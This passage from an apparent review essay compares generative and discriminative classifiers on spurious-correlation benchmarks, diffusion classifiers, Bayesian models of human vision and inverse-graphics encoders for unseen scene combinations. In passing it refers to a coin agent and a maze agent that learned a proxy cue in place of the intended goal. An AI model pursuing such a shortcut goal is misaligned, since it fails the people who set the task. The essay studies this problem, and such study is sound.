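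LDA gives more weight to a feature that agrees with the label more consistently, whether or not the developers intended the classifier to use it. If the spurious feature agreed with the label in 99% of cases and s stayed at 0.6, the spurious feature's weight would rise to about 49.5, and LDA would get practically every misleading case wrong. In the coin agent's training levels, the spurious feature was the wall, and it coincided with the reward every time.

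Some of LDA's errors at s = 0.6 occur because it assumes the spurious feature is normally distributed, when the feature takes only two values. LDA therefore gives the feature too much weight. With the correct weight, ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, the classifier would be right in 84% of the misleading cases.

*Logistic regression*, the discriminative counterpart of LDA, would find that correct weight if it had unlimited data, because it fits p(y|x) directly and its formula suits this problem. LDA's advantage in this example, at s = 0.15, is that it needs far fewer examples to get there. Li and colleagues added 1,024 features of pure noise and trained both methods on samples of different sizes. LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight with as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression kept relying on it until it had thousands. When they raised s to 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than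 logistic regression, both on ordinary data and in the misleading group.

Larger networks show a similar dependence on the amount of data. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets, using from 128 examples up to the full training data. With 12 layers, two kinds of generative classifier beat the discriminative one when examples were few. With a single layer, only the discriminative classifier kept improving as the data grew. These comparisons used ordinary test data, so they measure how well the classifiers learn from few examples, not whether they rely on shortcuts.

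To find out when each method does better, Li and colleagues drew "generalization phase diagrams." They fixed the training set at 32 examples and varied the scale of the spurious feature and the variance of the noise. The color of each point shows which method did better on ordinary data and which did better in the misleading group.

- With a lot of noise, LDA won on both measures, because logistic regression fitted the noise.
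- With little noise, logistic regression won on both.
- In between, when the spurious feature was also strong enough, logistic regression won on ordinary data and LDA won in the misleading group.
- The reverse of that mixed result hardly ever occurred.

The scale affects logistic regression because, when there are more features than examples, many boundaries can separate the training data perfectly. Logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and a feature with large values can widen the gap with only a small weight. As s increased across the diagrams, LDA relied more on the spurious feature and the noise.

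After seeing the scores, the researchers placed Waterbirds and FMoW in the region where the generative method wins on both measures, CelebA and CivilComments in the mixed region, and Camelyon on the border. The scale of a spurious feature is hard to measure in a collection of photographs, so developers can't yet use the diagrams to predict which method will do better on a new dataset.

### Comparison with pretrained classifiers

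Training every model from scratch makes the comparison fair, but few developers would build a classifier that way. Researchers who use these benchmarks usually start from networks already trained on large collections of images or text. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) starts from a ResNet-50 for pictures and the language model BERT for comments.

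Li and colleagues made one such comparison by taking a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million labeled images and training it further on CelebA. It improved, but it still did clearly worse than the generative classifier on the worst group when the two had the same ordinary accuracy.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) provides more recent scores. It proposes a discriminative method that gives more weight to training examples resembling the rare groups. It also lists scores for standard training, which are probably for pretrained networks, since that is the usual practice. The table shows the paper's worst-group accuracies beside those of the generative classifier.

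| Dataset | Generative, from scratch | Standard discriminative training (2026) | Discriminative with reweighting (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 62.6 | 90.9 |
| CelebA | 69.4 | 47.7 | 90.4 |
| CivilComments | 61.4 | 58.6 | 71.0 |

The generative classifier still does better than standard training, though only by 3 points on CivilComments. It does much worse than the reweighting method, but unlike the generative classifier, that method needs a validation set in which someone has labeled the group of each example, such as "waterbird on land". To label the groups, people have to know which feature is misleading. This is easy for birds and backgrounds. It would have been much harder for the staining differences between hospitals, and harder still for a shortcut nobody has thought of, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers most.

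Results from pretrained networks also cast doubt on the idea that discriminative models fail because they never learn the core feature. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a method called AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds when applied to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. AFR retrains only the last layer, so the layers below must already contain enough information about the bird, and the problem was how the last layer used it. The maze agent had a similar problem, since it tracked the cheese and still went to the corner.

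### A second set of results, and the cost of inference

In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (March 2026), Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk repeated the comparison on three of the five datasets. They again trained from scratch and chose settings by accuracy on ordinary data, but used a newer kind of diffusion model and replaced the ResNet discriminative classifiers with Transformers.

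They also tested a different sort of generative classifier. It cuts the picture into 256 pieces and predicts them one after another, given the label, much as a language model predicts words. One version always reads the pieces row by row. Another reads them in random orders and averages the log-likelihoods from 20 of those orders. These are the results for the larger models, with accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon and worst-group accuracy for the others:

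| Classifier | CelebA | FMoW | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminative | 35.9 | 14.0 | 53.8 |
| Diffusion | 59.6 | 27.4 | 52.5 |
| Piece by piece, row order | 59.4 | 18.9 | 50.1 |
| Piece by piece, random orders | 63.9 | 27.3 | 76.3 |

The advantage of diffusion models held up on CelebA and FMoW but disappeared on Camelyon, where Li and colleagues had found a gain of 12.5 points but described their results as noisy. The smaller models also showed little difference on Camelyon, with 58.6% for diffusion and 58.1% for standard training.

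On the same dataset, reading the pieces in random orders instead of row by row raised the score by 26 points. Both versions model the whole picture given the label, so that objective can't explain the difference. Sudakov and colleagues found that a single order tends to pick up on isolated parts of an object, while the average over many orders reflects more of its shape. The 76.3% is high compared with the other numbers in the column, but an ordinary ResNet reached 78.3% in the earlier experiments, so the choice of network can matter as much as the choice between generative and discriminative training.

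Sudakov and colleagues also compared generative classifiers with DINOv2, a strong discriminative method that first learns from images without labels. All the models learned from the same set of about 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. On ordinary test images, DINOv2 scored 82.7% and the random-order classifier 81.3%. The random-order classifier did better on artistic renditions (53.0% against 48.6%), sketches and noisy images. DINOv2 did better on photographs selected because they fool classifiers (34.5% against 23.3%). The diffusion classifier scored clearly lower than DINOv2 on ordinary images and renditions, and was at most slightly ahead on any test. Much of the advantage that diffusion models have over standard training may therefore disappear when they are compared with a better discriminative method.

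The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. An ordinary classifier runs its network once per picture. The diffusion classifier of Li and colleagues needs 200 runs to decide between two labels, an amount of computation they call impractically high. The number of runs grows with the number of labels because each label needs its own estimate. At the 250 runs per label that Sudakov and colleagues used, choosing among 1,000 labels takes 250,000 runs per picture, unless the procedure discards unlikely labels early. For this reason, Sudakov and colleagues tested on only 2,000 images from several of the larger sets.

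The random-order classifier is up to 25 times faster than diffusion, since one run gives the likelihood for one order. Generative text classifiers also take less compute than diffusion, needing one run per label. Sudakov and colleagues suggest training a fast discriminative model to imitate a generative classifier. Nobody has shown that the imitating model would keep the generative classifier's robustness, and it could also learn a shortcut to that classifier's answers.

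### When the generative model itself relies on the background

A classifier that models the whole picture can rely on the background more than a discriminative one does. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, found this in Stable Diffusion 2, a public model that generates pictures from text. They turned it into a classifier by checking which description, such as the name of an animal, gave the lowest error in predicting the noise added to a picture. They compared it with a version of CLIP that has the same text component. Both models classified pictures from 20 classes, first with the original backgrounds and then with altered ones.

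| Background | Diffusion classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting color | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points when the background changed, while CLIP lost 6 to 7. The diffusion classifier also did worse with the background removed than on the original pictures, so it had been using the background to identify the object.

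Fathi and colleagues trace this to how the classifier adds up its errors over the whole picture. In an invented example, a waterbird covers 10% of a picture of a forest. The label "waterbird" reduces the average error on the bird by 0.08, and the label "landbird" reduces the average error on the forest by 0.01. Over the whole picture, "waterbird" reduces the average error by 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, and "landbird" reduces it by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The classifier therefore picks "landbird", although the evidence from the bird is eight times as strong per pixel.

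An exact likelihood would not have this problem. Once one corner of the picture shows a forest, more forest is expected whatever the bird is, so the background counts as one piece of evidence regardless of its size. The calculation for the cow on the beach treated the background this way. A diffusion classifier only approximates the likelihood, and researchers choose the approximation for its accuracy. Sudakov and colleagues found that one diffusion model classified 75.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly when all noise levels were weighted equally, and 66.3% with the weighting that gives a proper bound on the likelihood. The more accurate version is therefore further from Bayes' rule.

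The study shows that classifying by reconstruction doesn't always make a system attend to the object. It doesn't refute the Waterbirds result, because Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures, without a training set in which the same two labels appeared on both backgrounds, and CLIP is a stronger baseline than a ResNet trained from scratch. In a different test, which showed two objects, the diffusion classifier was less likely than CLIP to attach the color of one to the other.

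Diffusion models can also learn a spurious correlation. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, Sakurai and Yamanishi (November 2026) trained small diffusion models on synthetic data in which a label and a second attribute nearly always went together. They asked the models for combinations that were extremely rare in training and measured how far the generated points lay from the true ones. The models often produced distorted results.

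*Classifier-free guidance* is a common technique for making a diffusion model follow its instructions more strongly. On one dataset it roughly doubled the median distance, from 0.73 to 1.56, by pulling the results toward common combinations, but on the other it reduced the distance from 4.79 to 4.08. Sakurai and Yamanishi got better results on both datasets by training the models further with more weight on rare combinations, which again requires knowing which attribute to correct for.

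They studied image generation rather than classification, but the weakness would carry over. If a model represents waterbirds in forests poorly, its error under the correct label will be too high, and it may assign another label. The Waterbirds training set does include some of these pictures, so a combination absent from training would be a harder test.

One way to look for such problems in a generative classifier is to generate pictures with it and inspect them. Li and colleagues did this at several points while training their CelebA model, starting from the same noise each time. As training went on, the model became more likely to produce blond men, a sign that it was separating hair color from gender.

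The check has limits, because good classification doesn't require good pictures. The same model reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two labels, while its pictures still had obvious flaws. Li and colleagues also give a formula for a classifier whose pictures can be as uninformative as one likes:

p̃(x|y) = λ · p(x|y) + (1 − λ) · q(x)

Here q is any model that ignores the label, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Since q adds the same amount for every label, the ranking of the labels and the accuracy stay the same. But when λ is close to 0, nearly every picture the combined model generates comes from q, and a developer would learn nothing from those pictures about which features decide the label.

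## Human vision as inference, and diffusion models that err as people do

People easily recognize a cow on a beach, which makes human vision the standard example of a system that copes with new conditions. Yuille and Kersten, like Helmholtz before them, hold that vision works by inferring the causes of an image. If they are right, and if image generators turned into classifiers make the same mistakes as people, that would be some reason to expect latent-cause models to cope with new conditions too. The evidence on both points is mixed.

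### Sight and touch

In the Bayesian account of perception, each sense gives noisy measurements, which the brain uses to estimate latent variables such as an object's size.

Suppose a person looks at a raised ridge and also feels it between finger and thumb. Sight gives a height of 54 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and touch gives 60 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, and no height is more likely than another beforehand, the most probable height is a weighted average. Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance:

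weight of sight = (1/2²) / (1/2² + 1/4²) = 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8

weight of touch = 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 0.2

estimate = 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 60 = 55.2 mm

standard deviation = √(1 / 0.3125) ≈ 1.8 mm

The combined estimate is more precise than either sense alone. Combining the senses also lets one stand in when the other fails or gets worse (Ernst, 2006). If fog raised the standard deviation of sight to 8 mm, the weights would swap and the estimate would move to 58.8 mm.

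People behave roughly like this. Researchers can measure the precision of each sense separately, then predict how people will judge a ridge whose visible height differs slightly from its felt height. As the picture gets noisier, people's judgments move toward the felt height about as far as the formula predicts. The two heights differed by at most 11% in these experiments, and with larger differences the brain may ignore one sense instead of averaging.

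This kind of reweighting helps after a distribution shift only if the system can detect that a cue has become unreliable. Fog makes it visibly harder to see, but grass in a photograph looks just as sharp when it no longer indicates cows.

### A mask that looks like a face

The example above gave every height the same prior probability. A strong prior can override evidence that is correct. In the *hollow-face illusion*, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face bulging toward the viewer, although shading and the difference between the two eyes' views indicate that it is hollow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 of every 1,000 face-like objects bulge outward, and that the depth signals are 50 times as probable if the object is hollow:

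odds that it is hollow = (1 / 999) × 50 ≈ 0.05

The viewer should still be 95% sure of seeing an ordinary face. The same prior gives the right answer for nearly every face the viewer will ever meet, and it makes the error predictable, since hollow faces look convex and not the other way round. An inverse graphics model that Yildirim and colleagues published in 2020 reproduces the illusion, as Fukiage (2026) notes in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*

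Human vision clearly represents depth, but in the illusion it fails the second condition, which is correct inference in new situations. Knowing that the object is a mask doesn't make the illusion go away, so a correct belief in one part of a system may not correct an error in another.

### Matching upside-down faces

People recognize upside-down faces less accurately than upright ones, but their accuracy drops less than an ordinary face-recognition network's does. Yilmaz, Muellner and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient inverse graphics with a differentiable generative model explains robustness of perception*, tested whether a search for the causes of an image could explain the difference. In their system, an encoder first estimates a face's three-dimensional shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting from a photograph. A graphics program then draws a face from these estimates, and the system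 adjusts them until the drawing resembles the photograph.

Each of the 1,560 trials showed a target face and two others, one of them the same person. People, who had no time limit, picked the right one in 87.5% of upright trials and 76.8% of inverted ones. The encoder's first estimate matched human accuracy on upright faces, but the system needed hundreds of search steps, up to about 1,000, to match it on inverted ones. People also took significantly longer over inverted faces. Neither the encoder alone nor a network that had learned only to identify people reached human accuracy on inverted faces, although both had trained on the same 422,000 photographs.

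Once the system had worked out a face's pose and lighting, it could ignore them and compare faces by shape and texture alone, which is the benefit that separate latent variables are supposed to bring. For inverted faces, however, the researchers flipped the estimated pose by hand and lined up the eyes, nose and mouth before the main search began. The search compared both pixels and features from a neural network, and other choices of features gave worse results. The comparison with human response times used averages, not individual trials.

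Recordings from monkeys give more direct evidence about the brain. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas in macaque inferotemporal cortex* (2020) finds that standard image networks account for only some of the areas that respond to faces. These networks lack feedback from later stages to earlier ones, and the paper suggests generative models as one way to supply it. But the failure of standard networks leaves many alternatives open besides generative models.

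### Whether a Bayesian model can be wrong

Bowers and Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and the assumed penalties for errors until a Bayesian model fits almost any behavior. If the data had come out differently, they say, someone would have built another Bayesian model and still concluded that the mind is nearly optimal. They call such models "just-so stories" and complain that modelers rarely test them against simpler explanations.

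Bowers and Davis give an example from vision in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, a second article from the same year. A 2002 model by Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained certain motion illusions as the best possible guesses from poor evidence. To match people's judgments better, the modelers added a function that converts an image's contrast into perceived contrast. Bowers and Davis object that this function was not a core part of the theory, yet the modelers still called the illusions "optimal percepts" in their title.

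In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that the critics confuse the Bayesian framework with the models built in it. A model with a stated prior and likelihood makes predictions that can fail. Nobody can refute the framework directly, but the same is true of the germ theory of disease. Scientists keep such frameworks as long as they produce useful models. Neural network models of the mind also have many adjustable parts, which are harder to see than those in Bayesian models. Griffiths and colleagues also deny that a Bayesian model has to describe what happens inside the head. They compare it to aerodynamics, which helps explain how birds fly without describing bones and muscles.

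Bowers and Davis answered that they had claimed only that Bayesian models were no more constrained than others, not that they were more flexible. A later critique, *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, adds that researchers also choose which tasks to model.

The distinction between models and frameworks is sound, but it means that a result is more convincing the less the modelers could adjust. In the experiments on sight and touch, the weights came from separate measurements, which left little to adjust. The hollow-face calculation is much weaker evidence, because any prior well above 50 to 1 would produce the illusion. It would be a real test if someone measured the prior independently and used it to predict how much depth information would break the illusion. The face-matching study falls in between. One system had to account for both orientations and for the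 extra time people took, but its designers chose the features and corrected the pose.

### Image generators as classifiers

Researchers have less room to fit a model to people when it is trained without human judgments. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, reported the first striking results from such models. They classified pictures with the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion by choosing the label under which the model reconstructed the picture best. They also used Parti, which predicts a picture piece by piece. They tested the models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs, for which 90 people had already given 85,120 answers in a laboratory.

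One set combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a bottle covered in bear fur. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that follow the shape, out of all answers that follow either shape or texture. *Error consistency* measures whether two observers go wrong on the same images:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers count as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of images by chance, and κ is 0. If they instead agree on 90% of images, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

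The table's figures for people's accuracy and error consistency come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). The other figures come from Jaini and colleagues.

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
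| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

All three generators had a shape bias within the human range of 92% to 99%, which no discriminative model had reached. Imagen's errors also matched people's more closely than any earlier model's had, but those of Stable Diffusion and Parti matched no better than the best discriminative models' did. The evidence that generative classifiers err as people do therefore comes mostly from Imagen, except on the images with conflicting shape and texture, where all three models' error patterns were closer to people's.

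Jaini and colleagues also tested the generators on four pictures that people see in more than one way. Given the famous drawing that can be a rabbit or a duck, the generators reconstructed a rabbit facing right when asked for a rabbit and a duck facing left when asked for a duck. This matches what people see, but a test on four pictures is a demonstration rather than a measurement.

Rotated images were a clear exception. All three generators recognized them much worse than people did, and also had difficulty producing an upside-down dog on request. Learning to generate pictures had evidently not given them a separate variable for orientation that they could adjust freely.

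### Data, noise and blur

Li and colleagues name two other possible causes of such results: the generators had trained on extra data, and diffusion training may itself make a model resistant to distorted inputs. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in training data, size and resolution. Their results also depended on how they worded the labels. CLIP had a shape bias of 80% when they described each label with one phrase and 57% when they used 80 phrases.

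They tested the effect of noise by training a ResNet-50 on pictures with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test pictures were noisy as well. With noisy test pictures, though, its accuracy fell from 56% to 43% and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18. So a network can gain a much more human-like shape bias while making less human-like mistakes. Noise also can't fully explain the generators' results, because Parti is not a diffusion model.

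Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler difference. Imagen received its pictures at 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They took a publicly available version of CLIP and shrank or blurred its test pictures, with no further training:

| CLIP's test pictures | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, then enlarged | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
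| Blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Both changes gave a discriminative model a higher error consistency than Imagen's 0.31. A likely reason is that the people in the laboratory saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too short a time for human vision to pick up much fine detail. The best amount of blur closely matched measurements of that limit.

Shrinking the pictures does not fully explain the shape bias, since Stable Diffusion and Parti both had a shape bias above 90% with pictures of 512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels, respectively. But only the model given the shrunken pictures stood out for how well its errors agreed with people's.

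The cleanest comparison changes only the training objective. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used a network that gives every label y a score f(y) for a picture. The scores determine both the probability of each label and, up to a constant, the probability of the picture:

p(y|x) = exp f(y) / Σ exp f(y′)

p(x) ∝ Σ exp f(y′)

They trained 11 versions, shifting the emphasis in steps from the first probability to the second. Shape bias rose to nearly 70% as the generative share of the training increased. Generative training therefore seems to make a model rely more on shape, but not enough to explain the figures above 90%.

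A model that was partly generative and partly discriminative came closest to people's judgments in all six comparisons, which included judgments of glossiness and of ambiguous pictures. The best generative share ranged from about 30% to 80%. On glossiness, the purely discriminative version matched people better than the purely generative one, although an earlier result from networks with different designs showed the opposite.

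These findings may seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' text experiment, where learning p(x) as well as p(y|x) brought no improvement. One possible reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues' model predicted the words and the label in separate steps, whereas Chang Ortega and colleagues' network has to account for the picture using the label scores themselves.

### From human robustness to artificial systems

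Human vision shows that a physical system can recognize objects in a wide range of unfamiliar conditions. This success alone doesn't show which properties of human vision are responsible, because people differ from image classifiers in their experience, bodies and evolutionary history, as well as in any use they make of generative models.

Models can also outperform people. ViT-22B, an image classifier trained on 4 billion images, got 80% of the altered images right, compared with 72% for people who saw them briefly. Wolff and colleagues calculated that error consistency with people can be at most 0.674, and only for a model that is right about 67% of the time. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible consistency falls to zero, because a model that makes no errors can't share anyone else's. Beyond a certain point, developers therefore have to choose between higher accuracy and more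 humanlike errors.

Human-like behavior on one test may also not carry over to another. The version of Stable Diffusion that Jaini and colleagues tested classified images by shape rather than texture in 93% of cases. But in a test by Fathi and colleagues, a diffusion classifier recognized single objects in their natural colors only 77.6% of the time, against 95.8% for the comparison model. A model with a high shape bias can still make many errors, because the measure ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture.

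Fukiage's October 2026 study shows that image and video generators share some human perceptual weaknesses. He had people rate how natural altered pictures looked, then checked whether the alterations also increased the prediction errors of 25 generators. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is inverted. In standardized units, the effect on people's ratings was 2.73 for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones. The median effect on the generators' prediction errors was 2.24 for upright faces and 0.84 for inverted ones.

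The median correlation between the generators' errors and the ratings was 0.75 for individual faces, but only 0.33 for computer-drawn scenes with incorrect shadows, reflections or lighting. People notice a wrong shadow under a teapot but tolerate one under objects with less distinctive outlines, and the generators had the same weakness. However, the generators were much less sensitive than people to a reflection of the wrong color.

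A person checking a system's work will tend to miss mistakes caused by blind spots they share with it. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a more human-like model may reproduce people's biases and overconfidence, and is not guaranteed to be robust or safe. None of these experiments tests the third condition, whether a system's goal refers to the thing it perceives.

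## Inverse graphics on scenes with unseen combinations

The face-matching system of Yilmaz and colleagues did inverse graphics by searching for the scene that would reproduce a picture. It used a ready-made graphics program and handled one object at a time. Brady and colleagues studied a harder version, in which a system must learn how scenes produce pictures and then interpret scenes that combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. They could also run the same trained network with and without a search for causes, which the comparisons between generative and discriminative classifiers did not do.

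### Penguins in the desert

The researchers used 43,520 photorealistic computer-drawn pictures. Each shows one or two animals, from 32 kinds, against one of ten backgrounds. They split the pictures in three ways, so that the animals, backgrounds and textures appeared in training but certain combinations of them did not.

Their encoders cut a picture into patches, process them with a vision transformer (a common type of image network) and gather the results into three slots of 64 numbers each. A linear classifier, the readout, then names the animal or background in each slot. Some encoders learned from labels, while others were trained without them as the encoder half of a variational autoencoder, so that only the readout needed labels.

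On familiar combinations, all of them were correct about 99.8% of the time. The table's last column shows how accurate encoders trained from scratch were on unfamiliar combinations.

| Unseen combination | Example | Pictures with familiar combinations | Pictures with unseen combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | Penguin in a desert | 11,520 | 32,000 | Near 0% |
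| Animal and texture | Blue elephant | 27,520 | 16,000 | 53% to 65% |
| Two animals | Rhinoceros and caribou | 21,760 | 21,760 | 96% to 100% |

A network that always recognized the animal but guessed the background at random would get about a tenth of the pictures in the first row right. Scores near zero suggest that the encoders had learned which animals go with which backgrounds, and still answered with those pairings when they no longer held.

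The variational autoencoder did little better on these pictures, getting 7.9% right when the researchers ran only its encoder. Its generative training objective, reproducing whole pictures, did not prevent the failure.

In the last row, the two animals never overlapped, so each pixel depended on only one slot. Encoders handled that without help. The three splits also had different numbers of training pictures, but this can't fully explain the scores, because the split with two animals had fewer pictures than the one with textures and scored much higher.

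### Why a decoder is easier to constrain

To interpret unseen combinations, a system needs some assumption about how pictures arise. In the simplest case Brady and colleagues consider, each slot makes its own contribution to the picture and the contributions add up:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

This is the same as requiring that the cross-derivatives between slots vanish:

∂²f / ∂z_k ∂z_l = 0 whenever k ≠ l

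In words, changing the background changes each pixel by the same amount whatever the animal. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 30 for a cow on grass, 50 for a cow on sand and 40 for a penguin on grass. Replacing grass with sand adds 20, so the pixel's brightness must be 60 for a penguin on sand, even if no training picture shows that combination.

Real scenes are more complicated, because objects can hide what is behind them, as a penguin hides the sand. The full theory therefore adds products of latent variables from different slots, up to a chosen degree, and puts the condition on higher derivatives instead. The resulting class of processes for generating images is the largest for which anyone has proved that the familiar combinations determine the unfamiliar ones.

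Developers can impose the condition by building the decoder as a sum of this kind, or by penalizing cross-derivatives during training. They don't need pictures of the unseen combinations, because the condition concerns the slots, and an unseen combination is a known value in one slot together with a known value in another.

An invented world with two-pixel pictures shows why the same trick fails for encoders. The latent variable a, which is never negative, describes the animal, and b describes the background:

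x₁ = a² + b

x₂ = b

In every training picture, either a or b is zero. A decoder that had learned x₁ = a² + b + 3ab would fit all of these pictures, since ab is always zero. For a = b = 1, it would draw a first pixel of 5 when the true value is 2. But its cross-derivative is 3, so the constraint rules it out.

The correct encoder recovers the animal as a = √(x₁ − x₂). Another encoder might compute √(x₁ − x₂) + 3x₂(x₁ − x₂), which is also right on every training picture. On the new picture (2, 1), it returns 4, but the correct answer is 1. A ban on terms that mix the two pixels would exclude both this encoder and the correct one, because the square root also mixes them.

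When there are as many pixels as latent variables, as here, a more complicated condition can still separate the two encoders. But real pictures have far more pixels than latent variables. Most settings of the pixels are noise, and the possible pictures form a thin surface within the space of all settings. Brady and colleagues prove that a correct encoder's first and second derivatives at a given picture can then take almost any values. A condition still applies only to movements along the surface. To impose it at a picture of a penguin in a desert, developers would have to know which small changes to that picture lead to other possible pictures, which requires already knowing what penguins in deserts look like.

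The proof requires at least as many color values in a picture as the cube of the number of latent variables. The experiments used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which have enough color values for 53 latent variables. Counting equations suggests that the result still holds with more than 500.

Restricting the encoder's architecture doesn't help much either. Brady and colleagues show that, when there are as many pixels as latent variables, a family of encoders can approximate every continuous function if it contains the correct encoder for every additive process and the sum of any two members is also a member. Such a family therefore excludes almost nothing. Networks of a fixed size don't strictly meet the condition on sums, but infinitely wide ones do.

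Despite these results, training may happen to find an encoder that succeeds on new combinations, as it did with the two animals, but developers have no principled way to ensure that it does.

### Search and replay

One way to invert the decoder is to search for the latent values when a new picture arrives:

z* = the z that minimizes ‖x − f̂(z)‖²

Here x is the picture and f̂ is the learned decoder. In the two-pixel world, the faulty encoder returns a = 4 and b = 1 for the picture (2, 1). A correct decoder turns these values into (17, 1), which gives a squared error of 225. The search then lowers a to 1, where the error is zero.

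*Generative replay* trains the encoder in advance to handle new combinations. The researchers shuffle the slots of training pictures into new combinations and have the decoder draw the results. They then train the encoder to recover the slots from these drawings while keeping the decoder fixed. Afterward, the encoder handles a new picture in a single pass.

Replay greatly improved accuracy on unseen pairs of animals and backgrounds. In one experiment, a model with the constrained decoder reached 83.4% with replay, while the autoencoder reached 7.9% using its encoder alone. Adding search increased accuracy further. Replay could not produce new pairs of animals and textures, because the slots separated animals from backgrounds but not from their textures. Search still helped on those pairs with every encoder the researchers tried.

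The system must therefore invert its generative model as well as learn it, either on the new picture itself or beforehand on drawings of similar combinations. Moving the label in Li and colleagues' text experiment similarly showed that a model could learn to predict every word and still choose its label by a shortcut.

Replay prepares a system only for the kinds of novelty its developers can produce by rearranging slots. Search doesn't have this restriction, but it takes longer for each picture. At the speeds Brady and colleagues report, 750 steps of search on a batch of 32 pictures take about 160 seconds, or 5 seconds per picture. The 15,000 steps of replay take about 43 minutes, so replay takes less total time once a system has to interpret more than about 500 pictures. Training an encoder and decoder together is also slower, at 366 milliseconds per step, compared with 55 milliseconds for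 an encoder with labels.

Besides reproducing the picture, the search also minimized the readout's uncertainty about the labels, to keep the slots within the range the readout had learned to classify. Some of the gain may come from this second objective. It could be harmful outside the experiment, because it might lead the readout to give an animal of an unknown kind a confident but wrong label.

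The slots come in no fixed order, so the researchers matched them to the correct labels before computing the scores. That is reasonable for testing perception, but an agent whose goal concerned the penguin would also have to pick out the penguin's slot in each new scene. Correct slots therefore don't guarantee the third condition, that the goal refers to the right thing.

### Separate variables are not enough

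Inversion helps only if the decoder draws new combinations correctly. Brady and colleagues tested this by comparing the model with slots to an autoencoder that had one undivided list of latent numbers, as long as all the slots combined. Before search, the two did about equally well on unseen backgrounds. After 750 steps of search, the model with slots had improved far more.

The exact form of the constraint seems to matter less. Enforcing the formula directly would take too much computation for large networks, so the researchers used a penalty that discourages any pixel from drawing on more than one slot. For two slots, the penalty at a pixel is the product of the two attention weights, which measure how much the pixel draws on each slot. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25, while weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give about 0.05.

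Removing this penalty and letting patches of the picture influence one another lowered accuracy after replay only from 83.4% to 78.5%. The theory explains why a suitable decoder can generalize, but much of the practical benefit appears to come from having slots at all, or from tendencies of the training process that the theory doesn't cover.

Having separate latent variables does not guarantee success either. A representation is *disentangled* when each latent variable corresponds to one cause, such as shape or position. Montero and colleagues had earlier found that models with disentangled latent variables often fail on new combinations of those causes. A model can identify a shape and its position in a picture and still be unable to draw that shape there.

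*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* studies networks that generate pictures from disentangled latent variables. The networks tended to memorize training pictures and overlay them instead of composing each picture from its separate factors. When changes to the architecture or specially chosen training data forced networks to draw each factor in pixel space, they needed few examples to learn to combine the factors.

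This agrees with the result for the undivided autoencoder. Handling unseen combinations depends on whether the decoder, which turns latent variables into pixels, treats the causes separately, and inspecting the latent variables alone would not reveal that. A developer who found one variable for "penguin" and another for "desert" would still have to check whether the decoder could draw a penguin in a desert.

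### What large-scale pretraining can do

The paper by Brady and colleagues was originally titled *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*. In the newer title, the claim is phrased as a question, which suits the evidence better because some encoders generalized well without inverting anything.

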